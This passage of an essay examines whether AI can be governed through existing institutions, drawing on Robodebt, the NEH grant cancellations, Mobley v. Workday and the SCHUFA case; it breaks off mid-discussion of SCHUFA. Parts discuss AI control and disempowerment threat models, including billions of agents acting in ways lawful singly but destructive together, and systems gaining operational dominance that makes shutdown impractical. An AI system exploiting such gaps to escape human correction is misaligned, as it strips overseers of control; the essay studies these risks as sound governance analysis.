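# Governing AI through existing human institutions, and the limits of doing so

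## What the proposal says and how to test it

Societies already control many powerful actors that no single person could outthink or outwork. One school of thought about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that people can likewise govern AI systems, even very capable ones, with the institutions they already run: legislatures that grant and withhold powers, contracts, courts, licensed professions, chains of command, and firms that must answer for what they do. AI may well need new rules, on this view, but not a new supreme authority above all the present ones. Rival views put more hope in giving AI systems good values, or in creating a body with powers that no government now has.

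The case is strongest when it begins with the corporation. A large manufacturer can design an airliner, which none of its employees could do alone. It works in dozens of countries at once and outlives its founders. Civil services and armies are similar. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that lawmakers have spent centuries dealing with the harms that such more-than-human bodies cause. Legislators limited what these bodies could do, courts made them pay for damage, auditors checked their books, and voters or shareholders could remove their leaders. None of this required making the bodies good first or understanding everything that went on inside them. A defender can add that any new authority strong enough to rule over AI would also need governing, and that this would have to be done with the existing tools.

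A company cannot be imprisoned, so the law holds it accountable through the people who run it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a corporation is a legal person but acts through its board, and that its officers can be personally liable for what they do on its behalf. No AI system has legal personhood so far, so in law it is a tool used by someone who already answers to a court. The paper cites two scholars who think this link to an accountable person could break. Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that existing company statutes let an operating agreement give legal effect to an algorithm's states, so an autonomous system could direct a company without new legislation. Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that entity law of this kind would let algorithms operate beyond the effective reach of regulators.

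### Hanson's version and its successors

The economist Robin Hanson stated the idea early and bluntly in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote it just after a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots (his word for AIs in general) must have the right values. Hanson thought they had missed the larger point. He argued that a person who has to emigrate looks for a country where people will pay for her skills, goods are cheap, and she need not fear much for her life or property, rather than choosing one by how its residents answer surveys about their values.

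Hanson applied this to two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, he argued, people should want them to be as able as possible and law-abiding, since trading partners need not want the same things. Once robots far outclass people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. Humans would have few skills left to sell and would live off their property, so they would mostly need robots to respect property rights. This argument depends largely on his condition that the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects the humans. His reasoning is presumably that robots could not then strip humans of their rights without weakening a law they need themselves.

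Readers found two gaps in the proposal. One asked why engineers who can build a robot that values obedience to law would leave out other values. Another replied that for most of history people with small advantages used them to rig markets and courts, and that a shared law protects the weak only if it also prevents the concentration of power. The second objection is strongest in the retirement case, because a pensioner whose neighbours also staff the police and the courts depends on their restraint, whatever the law is.

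Current defenders disagree about how much of the old law will fit AI. Kolt's earlier article, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), drew principles for AI agents from the economics of delegation and the common law of agency. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little step-by-step direction. With Nicholas Caputo and colleagues, Kolt now works on "legal alignment", the design of AI systems that operate in accordance with legal rules and methods, which is close to the law-following AI of Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would give AI agents private-law rights, partly because they expect mutually profitable dealings to make humans safer. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents, the "A-corp". Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps generally to obey legal commands even if none of the AIs managing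 them care about lawfulness, because the law can take away resources the AIs need. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects fifty older devices for checking and refusing, from the football referee to the Church's devil's advocate, and recommends that AI laboratories adopt their equivalents. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect ordinary institutions to have time to adjust.

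Kolt is sympathetic to governing AI through law but has serious doubts. He calls the law's record with corporations and governments mixed, "to put it diplomatically". Much legal doctrine also depends on human traits, such as the care that a reasonable person would take or the guilty mind that most crimes require, and nobody has settled how to apply these to software. Worse, AI agents might number in the billions and rapidly make small decisions that are each lawful and harmless but together destructive. If such agents also help write and enforce the law, steering them by law becomes circular.

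A further difference is that corporations, ministries and armies have until now consisted of people. Those people could refuse an order, leak a memo or testify in court, and they worked at a speed that other people could follow. It is unclear how much of the law's success with powerful organisations depended on these traits.

### What each institution can do, and when

Before a system goes into use, a legislature, or an agency acting under a statute, can refuse permission, withhold funding, or grant permission with limits on what the system may decide and about whom. Control is easy at this stage because nothing has happened yet, but the legislature or agency has incomplete information because nobody has seen the system work on real cases.

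Once the system is running, control passes to the people who work with it. A doctor checks a machine's reading of a scan before acting on it, and a military officer approves or rejects a target. Engineers call it having a "human in the loop" when a rule requires a person to approve each action before it happens. That person can stop a single bad decision before it takes effect, which a parliament can't do, but has to keep up with the machine's pace.

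Courts mostly act after harm has been done. A judge can quash an unlawful decision, award damages and force an organisation to disclose how it reached its result, and the prospect of this makes careful organisations behave better in advance. But a court can act only if someone brings a case, and that person has to know that a system harmed them and be able to afford to sue.

Contracts and firms help govern AI throughout. A supplier can forbid certain uses and cut off a customer who ignores the ban, and a buyer can demand tests before paying. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a contract binds only those who sign it, and binds them least when the stakes are highest, because a laboratory facing a costly stop can withdraw or move the work to another jurisdiction. Inside the firm, managers decide every day which systems run, what access they have and who supervises them. Managers can act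 sooner than any outsider, but they also have the most to lose from switching off a profitable system.

### Formal and real authority

Each of these institutions gives somebody the right to decide, but that person may not be the one who makes the decision. For example, a minister might sign sixty letters and orders in one evening, all drafted by her department. Each takes effect because she signed it, and she could have refused any of them. But if she read only four closely, the officials who drafted the other fifty-six made those decisions.

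Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their examples, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. They add that a country's president controls only a small share of what the executive branch decides.

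They explain rubber-stamping by a difference in knowledge, following Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, and turn this explanation into a formal model. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things, the superior does better by approving the subordinate's work than by substituting a guess. Rubber-stamping can therefore be a sensible response to ignorance, and telling people to be more vigilant will not stop it. Overload makes it more likely, and so does urgency. For example, outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document usually have no choice but to accept it.

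Delegation is still reasonable, since a minister who read everything would slow the ministry down considerably. But signing a document unread is sensible only if the drafter's aims are close to the signer's own, and a person who signs unread is badly placed to find out whether they are. This becomes a problem when an AI system takes the drafter's place.

### Institutional control and its five conditions

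Real authority can move around an organisation without harm as long as somebody can take it back. This ability is called institutional control. It exists when identifiable people can notice a problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, and have a duty to answer for failing to do so. This definition condenses a longer one by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who distinguish institutional control from technical control, the actual ability to monitor, constrain or stop the machine. A laboratory may have technical control without institutional control if it has a working off switch but employs nobody in a position to press it.

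The same authors name four conditions for institutional control: information, authority, independence and time. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the diagnosis. The fifth condition, a workable fallback, comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which examines why an organisation might be unable to use an off switch that it has.

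Information means the people in charge can see what the system did and have some way to tell whether it was wrong. If they see only the system's summary of its own work, they have less information than they think.

Authority means the power to stop something, not just to recommend stopping it, and its holder has to be willing to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years but never used its strongest powers. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They conclude that a power to stop something is only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

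To keep a reviewer independent, her pay and promotion should not depend on saying yes, and the people she checks should not be able to dismiss her. The proposal uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what happens without independence. The regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Even when the other conditions are met, control can fail if it comes too late, because a warning after the harm can't prevent it. If a decision can't be reversed, control has to come before it is carried out.

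A fallback is a tested way to keep the work going after the system is switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but still find it hard to intervene because it has no acceptable way to carry on without the system. The fallback also has to be independent enough to survive the failure that made it necessary, since a backup that runs on the same model may well fail in the same way.

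More of one condition does not make up for too little of another. Even when all five are met, someone must still be accountable afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues mean more by this than giving an explanation. They consider the name on the record only a formality if a review cannot lead to correction or sanction.

Many ministries run entirely by people would also fail this test, as a defender of the proposal may point out, so it makes sense to ask in each case whether AI made control worse than it was before. The corporate analogy also calls for some caution, since the record it rests on includes the failures at Credit Suisse and Boeing.

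### Ten thousand decisions a day

A hypothetical case shows how quickly the conditions become hard to meet. An insurer uses a system that decides 10,000 claims a day, and a proper review of one decision takes 10 minutes. The insurer's 20 reviewers, working 7 hours each, have 140 hours a day, which is enough for 840 reviews. They can therefore review 8.4% of the day's decisions, leaving 9,160 without a proper review.

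Suppose company policy requires a person to approve every claim. The reviewers would have about 50 seconds for each of the day's 10,000 claims. A proper review takes ten minutes, so an approval would show only that the claim had appeared on a reviewer's screen. If the reviewers did full reviews and held back every claim they had not reached, the queue would grow by 9,160 a day. After one working week it would hold 45,800 claims, or more than 54 days of work. The insurer could avoid this backlog by employing 239 reviewers, but it would lose much of the saving that justified the system.

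Most organisations would review a sample, which can work well for finding repeated mistakes. If the system makes the same mistake on 1% of claims, or 100 a day, a random daily sample of 840 will contain about eight of them, and the chance that it contains none is well below one in a thousand. Reviewers who can recognise the mistake will probably find it on the first day. A one-off error has only an 8.4% chance of being in the sample. The insurer can therefore learn a good deal about its system from sampling, but sampling does very little for any one claimant. Reviewers could sensibly concentrate on the claims with the most at stake, but if the system picks those claims, it also determines what the reviewers see.

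Approval of the remaining 9,160 claims means at most that somebody once agreed to let the system settle claims of this kind, which can be a real decision. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that effective control does not require a person to approve every action, and that limits on what a system may do, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide part of that control. The insurer might cap the sums that the system can refuse, track its error rate and name a manager who must suspend it if that rate exceeds a set level. Signing 9,160 claims one by one at the end of the day adds no control beyond these measures, but makes it look as if a person had considered each claim.

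Suppose the manager does have to suspend the system. The insurer had about 240 claims handlers before the system arrived and now has 20. Even if settling a claim from scratch takes no longer than checking one, those 20 can settle only 840 a day, so more than 9,000 people a day go without an answer. This is an example of operational dominance, where a system does most of an institution's work and the institution has no adequate fallback. The manager still has the formal authority to suspend the system, but using it would hurt the claimants first, and she knows that when she decides whether the error rate is really so bad.

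This could have happened at the insurer without anyone choosing it. Handlers retired and nobody replaced them, and each vacancy was a reasonable saving. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe organisations giving away control "one delegation at a time", and the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* extends that worry to whole societies. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an organisation can avoid this loss of control if it keeps independent fallback systems and human expertise and tests the switch between them. Sixty handlers in regular practice could settle 2,520 claims a day, about a quarter of the total. That might cover the urgent claims if the insurer had worked out beforehand which ones were urgent and had tried running for a day without the system.

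## Legal authorisation: Australia's automated welfare debts

Unlike the insurer in that example, which was entitled to use its system, the Australian government ran one without a proper legal basis between July 2015 and November 2019. Under the scheme, known as Robodebt, the government demanded money back from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved compensation for them, Beach (2026) put the amount unlawfully demanded at A$1.763 billion or more, from about 433,000 people.

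The Social Security Act 1991 already based a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight, and Parliament would have had to pass another Act to change that. Robodebt is therefore a test of control by statute, in which elected representatives write the rules and ministers answer to Parliament for following them.

The software divided one number by another, compared the result with a third and generated letters. It was not AI, but its simplicity makes the case more useful for thinking about AI, because nobody in government could claim it was too complicated to understand. Government lawyers saw the flaw in 2014, before the program existed. If ministers, an ombudsman and a tribunal failed for four years to stop a program this simple, they would presumably find it harder to stop a system whose workings nobody can understand.

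Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that many bad outcomes come from systems that run exactly as their designers intended. An official who reviews the results at the end therefore does so after others have made the important choices. Robodebt fits this description well, though much of what went wrong was officials misleading other officials, which can happen without automation.

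### How averaging invents a debt

The tax office had records of what each employer had paid a person over a year, or over a shorter period the employer had named. The program divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period (26 for a full year) and compared each share with the income the person had reported for that fortnight. If the share was higher than the benefit rules allowed, and the person did not produce evidence against it, the program recorded an overpayment.

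For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose her job, and receive benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income while on benefit. Her employer's total for the year is A$26,000, which the program averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she spent on benefit, or A$13,000 in all, although she earned nothing in that time. Averaging also understates her income by the same amount while she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so this error does not offset the first.

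The debt calculated for her would depend on the benefit rules at the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that a claimant loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. The program would calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850. The scheme also added a 10% penalty, so she would receive a demand for A$6,435 even though she owes nothing.

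Averaging gives the right answer for a person who earned the same amount every fortnight and whose employer gave the correct dates for the job. Many people who move on and off benefits are not in that position. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* cites official statistics from 2014 showing that pay varied from one pay period to the next for about 53% of casual workers. Parliament had based the benefit on fortnightly income so that people would get help in the fortnights when they earned little.

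### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only started an inquiry. Officers picked about 20,000 files a year where an overpayment looked most likely, checked each file and contacted the person. If that didn't settle the matter, they required the employer to supply exact pay details. This account comes from the overview to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reprints the overview at length.

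Under the new scheme the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past tax years, which would have taken more than 43 years at the old rate. It sped up the reviews by dropping the officers' inquiries and treating the tax figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it. After the full launch in September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week.

The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients had to show what they had earned as much as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some of their employers had closed. Some recipients never saw the letter because it went to an old address, and anyone who did not respond got a debt by default. People who logged in could also end up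 with a debt, because if they confirmed the annual total, which was often correct, the program averaged it without warning them.

The department had reason to expect this, because only about 40% of people had made contact in its 2015 pilots. By 27 January 2017, according to its figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of everyone who had been through the online system.

In 2017 the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, wrote that the project had "effectively shifted complex fact finding" from the department, which runs the benefits service Centrelink, to the individual (quoted in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal*, 2017). This also removed much of the department's reason to care about accuracy. Investigating a doubtful file used the department's staff time, whereas a wrong letter left the recipient to do the work and might still bring in money.

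### How the legal warning disappeared

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law and policy. In late 2014 its in-house lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser there warned that debts calculated by averaging could be wrong. On 20 February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister, signed a minute that described the scheme and said it would need a change in the law. He agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary legislation.

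By 3 March the proposal prepared for Cabinet no longer included the warning. It said that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. It also said, falsely, that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. On 25 March the Cabinet committee that reviews spending approved it as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The whole package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

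A bill would have had to change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition inside and outside Parliament. Parliament could still have passed the bill, which would have made averaging lawful but no more accurate. Ministers, however, would have had to explain publicly how averaging affected people with irregular work. Officials avoided that debate by leaving averaging out of the proposal. Parliament kept formal authority over benefits, but in practice the two departments exercised it.

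The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered on what grounds the department could add a 10% penalty, which required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income. No one seems to have asked what entitled the department to demand the information, either. Its letters told people "You need to tell us", but they were not formal notices under any of the statutory powers to require it.

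### What ministers, the Ombudsman and the tribunal did

The Commission's harshest finding about Morrison, which Beach quotes, is that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make that obvious inquiry". Weeks earlier he had read that the scheme needed legislation, but the document he was now sponsoring said the opposite without explaining why. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that his conduct was not corrupt, which is compatible with the earlier finding that he failed to inquire.

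By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about them from debt collectors. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, responded with a media campaign that used information about individual recipients. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of his power and found that it discouraged criticism of the scheme. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* also describes criticism from inside government. An official named Taylor feared in February 2017 that the head of Human Services was being misled, and emailed her to say that the department's method of assessing income had changed dramatically within 18 months.

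The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, had opened an inquiry of his own accord in January 2017, partly to examine whether the scheme was legal. After he began, Social Services obtained and gave him a new legal opinion that averaging was open to the department "as a last resort", with no statute or case cited in support. Officials held back the 2014 advice until he pressed for it. When they sent it, they told him that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the tax figures, which was untrue because the plan had always included that opportunity.

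The Commonwealth Ombudsman published his report in April 2017. His office's summary, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), criticises usability, communication and planning. The full report accepted that the program's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers quoted it for the next two years to anyone who questioned the scheme. Deception only partly explains why the report accepted this, because by the time he reported, the Ombudsman held two contradictory opinions from the same department and decided not to raise the matter. A follow-up in April 2019 found "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019).

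Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where recipients could challenge a debt, correctly ruled that an average alone could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight, and set debts aside. Human Services disagreed with these decisions but did not appeal them. It recalculated the debts of those who had won and kept averaging other recipients' incomes. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, later claimants had no easy way to learn that others had won on the same point.

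In 2018 one such decision finally reached Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm sent draft advice that the department could not determine benefits by averaging. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

The tribunal had information and independence, two of the five conditions for institutional control, but it lacked a third, authority over the scheme as a whole. The ministers had that authority, and from early 2017 at the latest they had plenty of reason to use it.

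### How it ended

Two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the government's solicitors advised in March that no statute allowed the department to presume a steady income. The department could defend averaging and get a ruling, or recalculate the debt to zero and hope the case would end. It recalculated, as it had done with the tribunal. A public body that can drop any claim can keep the courts from reviewing a rule for a long time, and each dropped claim costs it little compared with what the rule brings in.

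The case prompted the department to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal counsel. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period in question. The second case, Amato, was settled in November 2019, and the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November, just before the settlement became formal and nearly five years after the first legal warning, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone.

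Lawyers for the recipients filed a class action the same day. In 2020 the government agreed to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging and to cancel those still unpaid. The Royal Commission put the refunds at A$746 million, to about 381,000 people. Beach puts the amount the government had recovered from them at about A$751 million. The class action settled for another A$112 million, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021.

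The Royal Commission reopened the matter by publishing thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen. These supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care. Two members of the class sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to a new one. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The court approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, including up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of the earlier A$112 million.

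Most people who paid money towards an unlawful debt can choose either a fixed payment of A$1,750 or an assessment of their own losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if the debt contributed to that death. The administrators expect to finish the individual payments in July 2028, 13 years after the debt scheme began.

Holding individuals to account took almost as long. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in a sealed chapter it referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, but its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent delegate reversed the decision. The commission's *Operation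 Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six and cleared the other four of corruption. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

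### What Australia has done since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under this framework, people affected by automated decisions would have a clear route to review, departments would explain in plain language how the process works, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also suggested giving a body the power to audit automated decisions for technical soundness and fairness.

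Other recommendations address how the warning disappeared in early 2015. Every new policy proposal would have to state whether it needs a change in the law, which is a separate question from whether Parliament has authorised the spending. Any legal advice on that point would go to Cabinet with the proposal. Department heads would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and the tribunal's successor would publish important first-level decisions on social security.

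In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only "in principle". The Commission's list also has an unnumbered 57th entry, to repeal the exemption of Cabinet documents from the freedom of information law. The anti-corruption commission reported in March 2026 that the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman were in place. These changes would make it harder to repeat what Withnell and Wilson did. The recommendation on automation is weaker, because a government can keep a promise to "consider" legislation without passing any.

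### The humanities grants

The question of authority arose in a different form in the United States in April 2025, when the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over US$100 million. Michael McDonald, its acting chair, formally made the decision. But officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group set up under President Trump, had directed a review of Biden-era grants for links to subjects such as diversity and "gender ideology". They had used ChatGPT to help decide which grants to cut.

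Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued. On 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them and barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations. SDNY Blog, which covers her New York federal court, reports that she found DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end, though no statute gave them any authority. In the terms used here, the chair had formal authority and the DOGE officials had real authority, and the court did not accept that his signature made their decisions lawful. She also found that the selection discriminated by viewpoint, which the First Amendment forbids, and violated the guarantee of equal protection.

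McMahon held that the government was responsible for what ChatGPT produced, because the two are not "distinct actors for constitutional purposes". The Miami Herald quotes her as finding "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE staff had meaningfully reviewed whether the program's reasons made sense. A careful review would not have cured the lack of authority, because DOGE staff had no power to cancel the grants. If McDonald had sorted the grants himself by the same criteria, the objection about authority would no longer apply, but the objection about viewpoint presumably still would.

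The grant holders got their ruling 13 months after the cancellations, far sooner than the people who received Robodebt letters. Organisations with lawyers supported them, and a single decision had affected them all, so the government could not easily end the case by returning one person's money.

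## Courts: lawsuits over automated hiring and credit scoring

The scholars who lost their humanities grants knew which agency had cancelled them. But a rejected job applicant usually gets a short email or nothing, so she can't tell whether a recruiter read her application or a program ranked it so low that nobody did.

A court can control an automated hiring or credit-scoring program without operating it, but first somebody must have standing to sue. In a US federal court, that means an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. Few applicants have sued, and experts think one reason is that many don't know employers use these tools.

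Once a case is under way, the judge can order the defendant to disclose documents, data and test results. This helps only if the records exist and the plaintiff can pay someone to interpret them. To establish liability, the plaintiff must then show that the conduct broke a law and that the law binds a particular person or company. When one firm builds a system and another uses it, each can argue that the other is responsible.

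If the plaintiff wins, the judge can award damages, which make the conduct expensive, or forbid it with an injunction. An injunction against software has to be precise enough for the judge to tell later whether the company obeyed, which is difficult if the company keeps retraining the model. A defendant can avoid a ruling by giving the plaintiff what she asked for, as the Australian government tried to do when it recalculated Masterton's debt to zero.

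### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, rather than the employers that used its screening tools, for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and that all of them turned him down.

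His surviving claims rest on disparate impact, which occurs when a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose 400 people over 40 and 600 younger people apply for jobs, and a program marks 80 of the older group (20%) and 240 of the younger group (40%) as good matches. A plaintiff has to show a significant gap like this one, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the gap. Without the applicants' ages, no one can calculate the gap from the total of 320 good matches among 1,000 applicants.

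Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), she found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" Mobley was calling discriminatory, but she let him amend the complaint.

His lawyers then made a new argument for holding Workday liable for the rejections. Federal discrimination law binds employers and their agents, and the lawyers argued that Workday's customers had made it their agent by delegating part of the hiring decision to it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported him in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024).

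Lin accepted this theory in July 2024, though at that stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. She wrote that rejecting the theory would let companies escape liability by saying they had handed hiring over to someone else, or to AI (quoted in Livermore Vine's *Workday facing discrimination lawsuit over AI hiring software*, 2024). She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones, the maker would not be liable, because the employer chose the criterion. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

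Some of Mobley's evidence was about timing. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Lin recounted that Mobley had applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. This suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show discrimination. A simple filter set up by the employer, such as one requiring a licence, could also reject people at that hour. Workday would then be in the same position as a company whose spreadsheet software an employer uses to filter applicants.

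Workday's defence relies on its customers' formal authority over hiring. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes," the company said in a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Mobley's theory is about real authority. A recruiter with 1,000 applications who opens only the ones marked "strong" has let the program reject the rest, even if she could have opened any of them. Lin's test is easier to meet, since a vendor may be liable for taking part in a decision even when a recruiter has the final say.

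### 1.1 billion rejections

In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. American age discrimination law requires each person to opt in, so they first had to hear about the case. Workday objected that the group was too large, saying that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications since September 2020 and that hundreds of millions of people might try to join. Lin replied in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to withhold notice.

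The 1.1 billion figure refers to applications, not people, and includes applications to employers that never turned on the AI features. Nobody has yet established how many applications the AI features scored.

Lin solved the problem of standing by defining the injury as the loss of an equal chance to compete, so an applicant who wants an injunction doesn't have to prove that she would have been hired. But she must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened her application, which she can't find out for herself.

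That information is in Workday's systems. The company's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' personal data except under a court order, and Workday admitted that it can see which customers have turned on the AI features. Lin suggested that graduation years could stand in for missing ages. However, a 2026 order, covered on the Duane Morris blog, restricted what the plaintiffs could learn about Workday's bias tests and applicant data. The law firm's podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, describes the plaintiffs' case in detail.

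The table shows how long each ruling took. Mobley's complaint gives the dates of his applications only as 2017 onwards, so the table is based on the assumption that his first rejection came by the end of that year.

| Date | Stage | Years since end of 2017 | Years since he sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Judge dismisses first complaint, with permission to amend | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| 12 July 2024 | Workday may be liable as an agent | 6.5 | 1.4 |
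| 16 May 2025 | Other applicants may join the age claim | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 6 March 2026 | Applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the age law | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| 22 June 2026 | Claims under California law may proceed | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| 9 March 2027 | Hearing on whether applicants may sue as groups | 9.2 | 4.0 |

More than five of these years passed before Mobley sued. The court didn't cause that delay, but a person can hardly sue over a pattern of rejections until there is one. Since then Lin has ruled several times on who may sue, whom they may sue and under which law, but not on whether the tools discriminate. Workday handled almost a million applications a day in 2024. At that rate it will have handled about 1.5 billion between the complaint and the 2027 hearing, and so far no order has changed how its software treats any of them.

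The March 2026 ruling could still be overturned on appeal. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. Lin disagreed, partly because she found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive (HR Dive, 2026). The agency's support is now less certain, since President Trump ordered it in 2025 to stop using the disparate-impact theory. One advantage of control by courts is that a private lawsuit can continue when a regulator withdraws, but the plaintiffs then have to find the money and experts themselves.

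### Where the case stood in late 2026

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, so one trial can settle whether it disadvantages a protected group. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

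Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features using different training data, and that each customer configures them. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the disclosed data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. If this description of the expert's work is accurate, the age claim has a serious problem, because the plaintiffs have to prove a gap between age groups.

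Workday also points out that applicants described the same experience, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But applicants can learn little from a rejection. A tool could halve one age group's chances while every rejected person in both groups got the same email, so the similar experiences don't show that the tools treat older and younger people alike.

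If Lin agrees to break up the group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers think individual suits are unrealistic because they are costly and complex. Without the group, most members would probably not pursue their claims.

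### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the same defence more directly in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, uses people's records to estimate how likely they are to repay, and sells the resulting score to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known in the case as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

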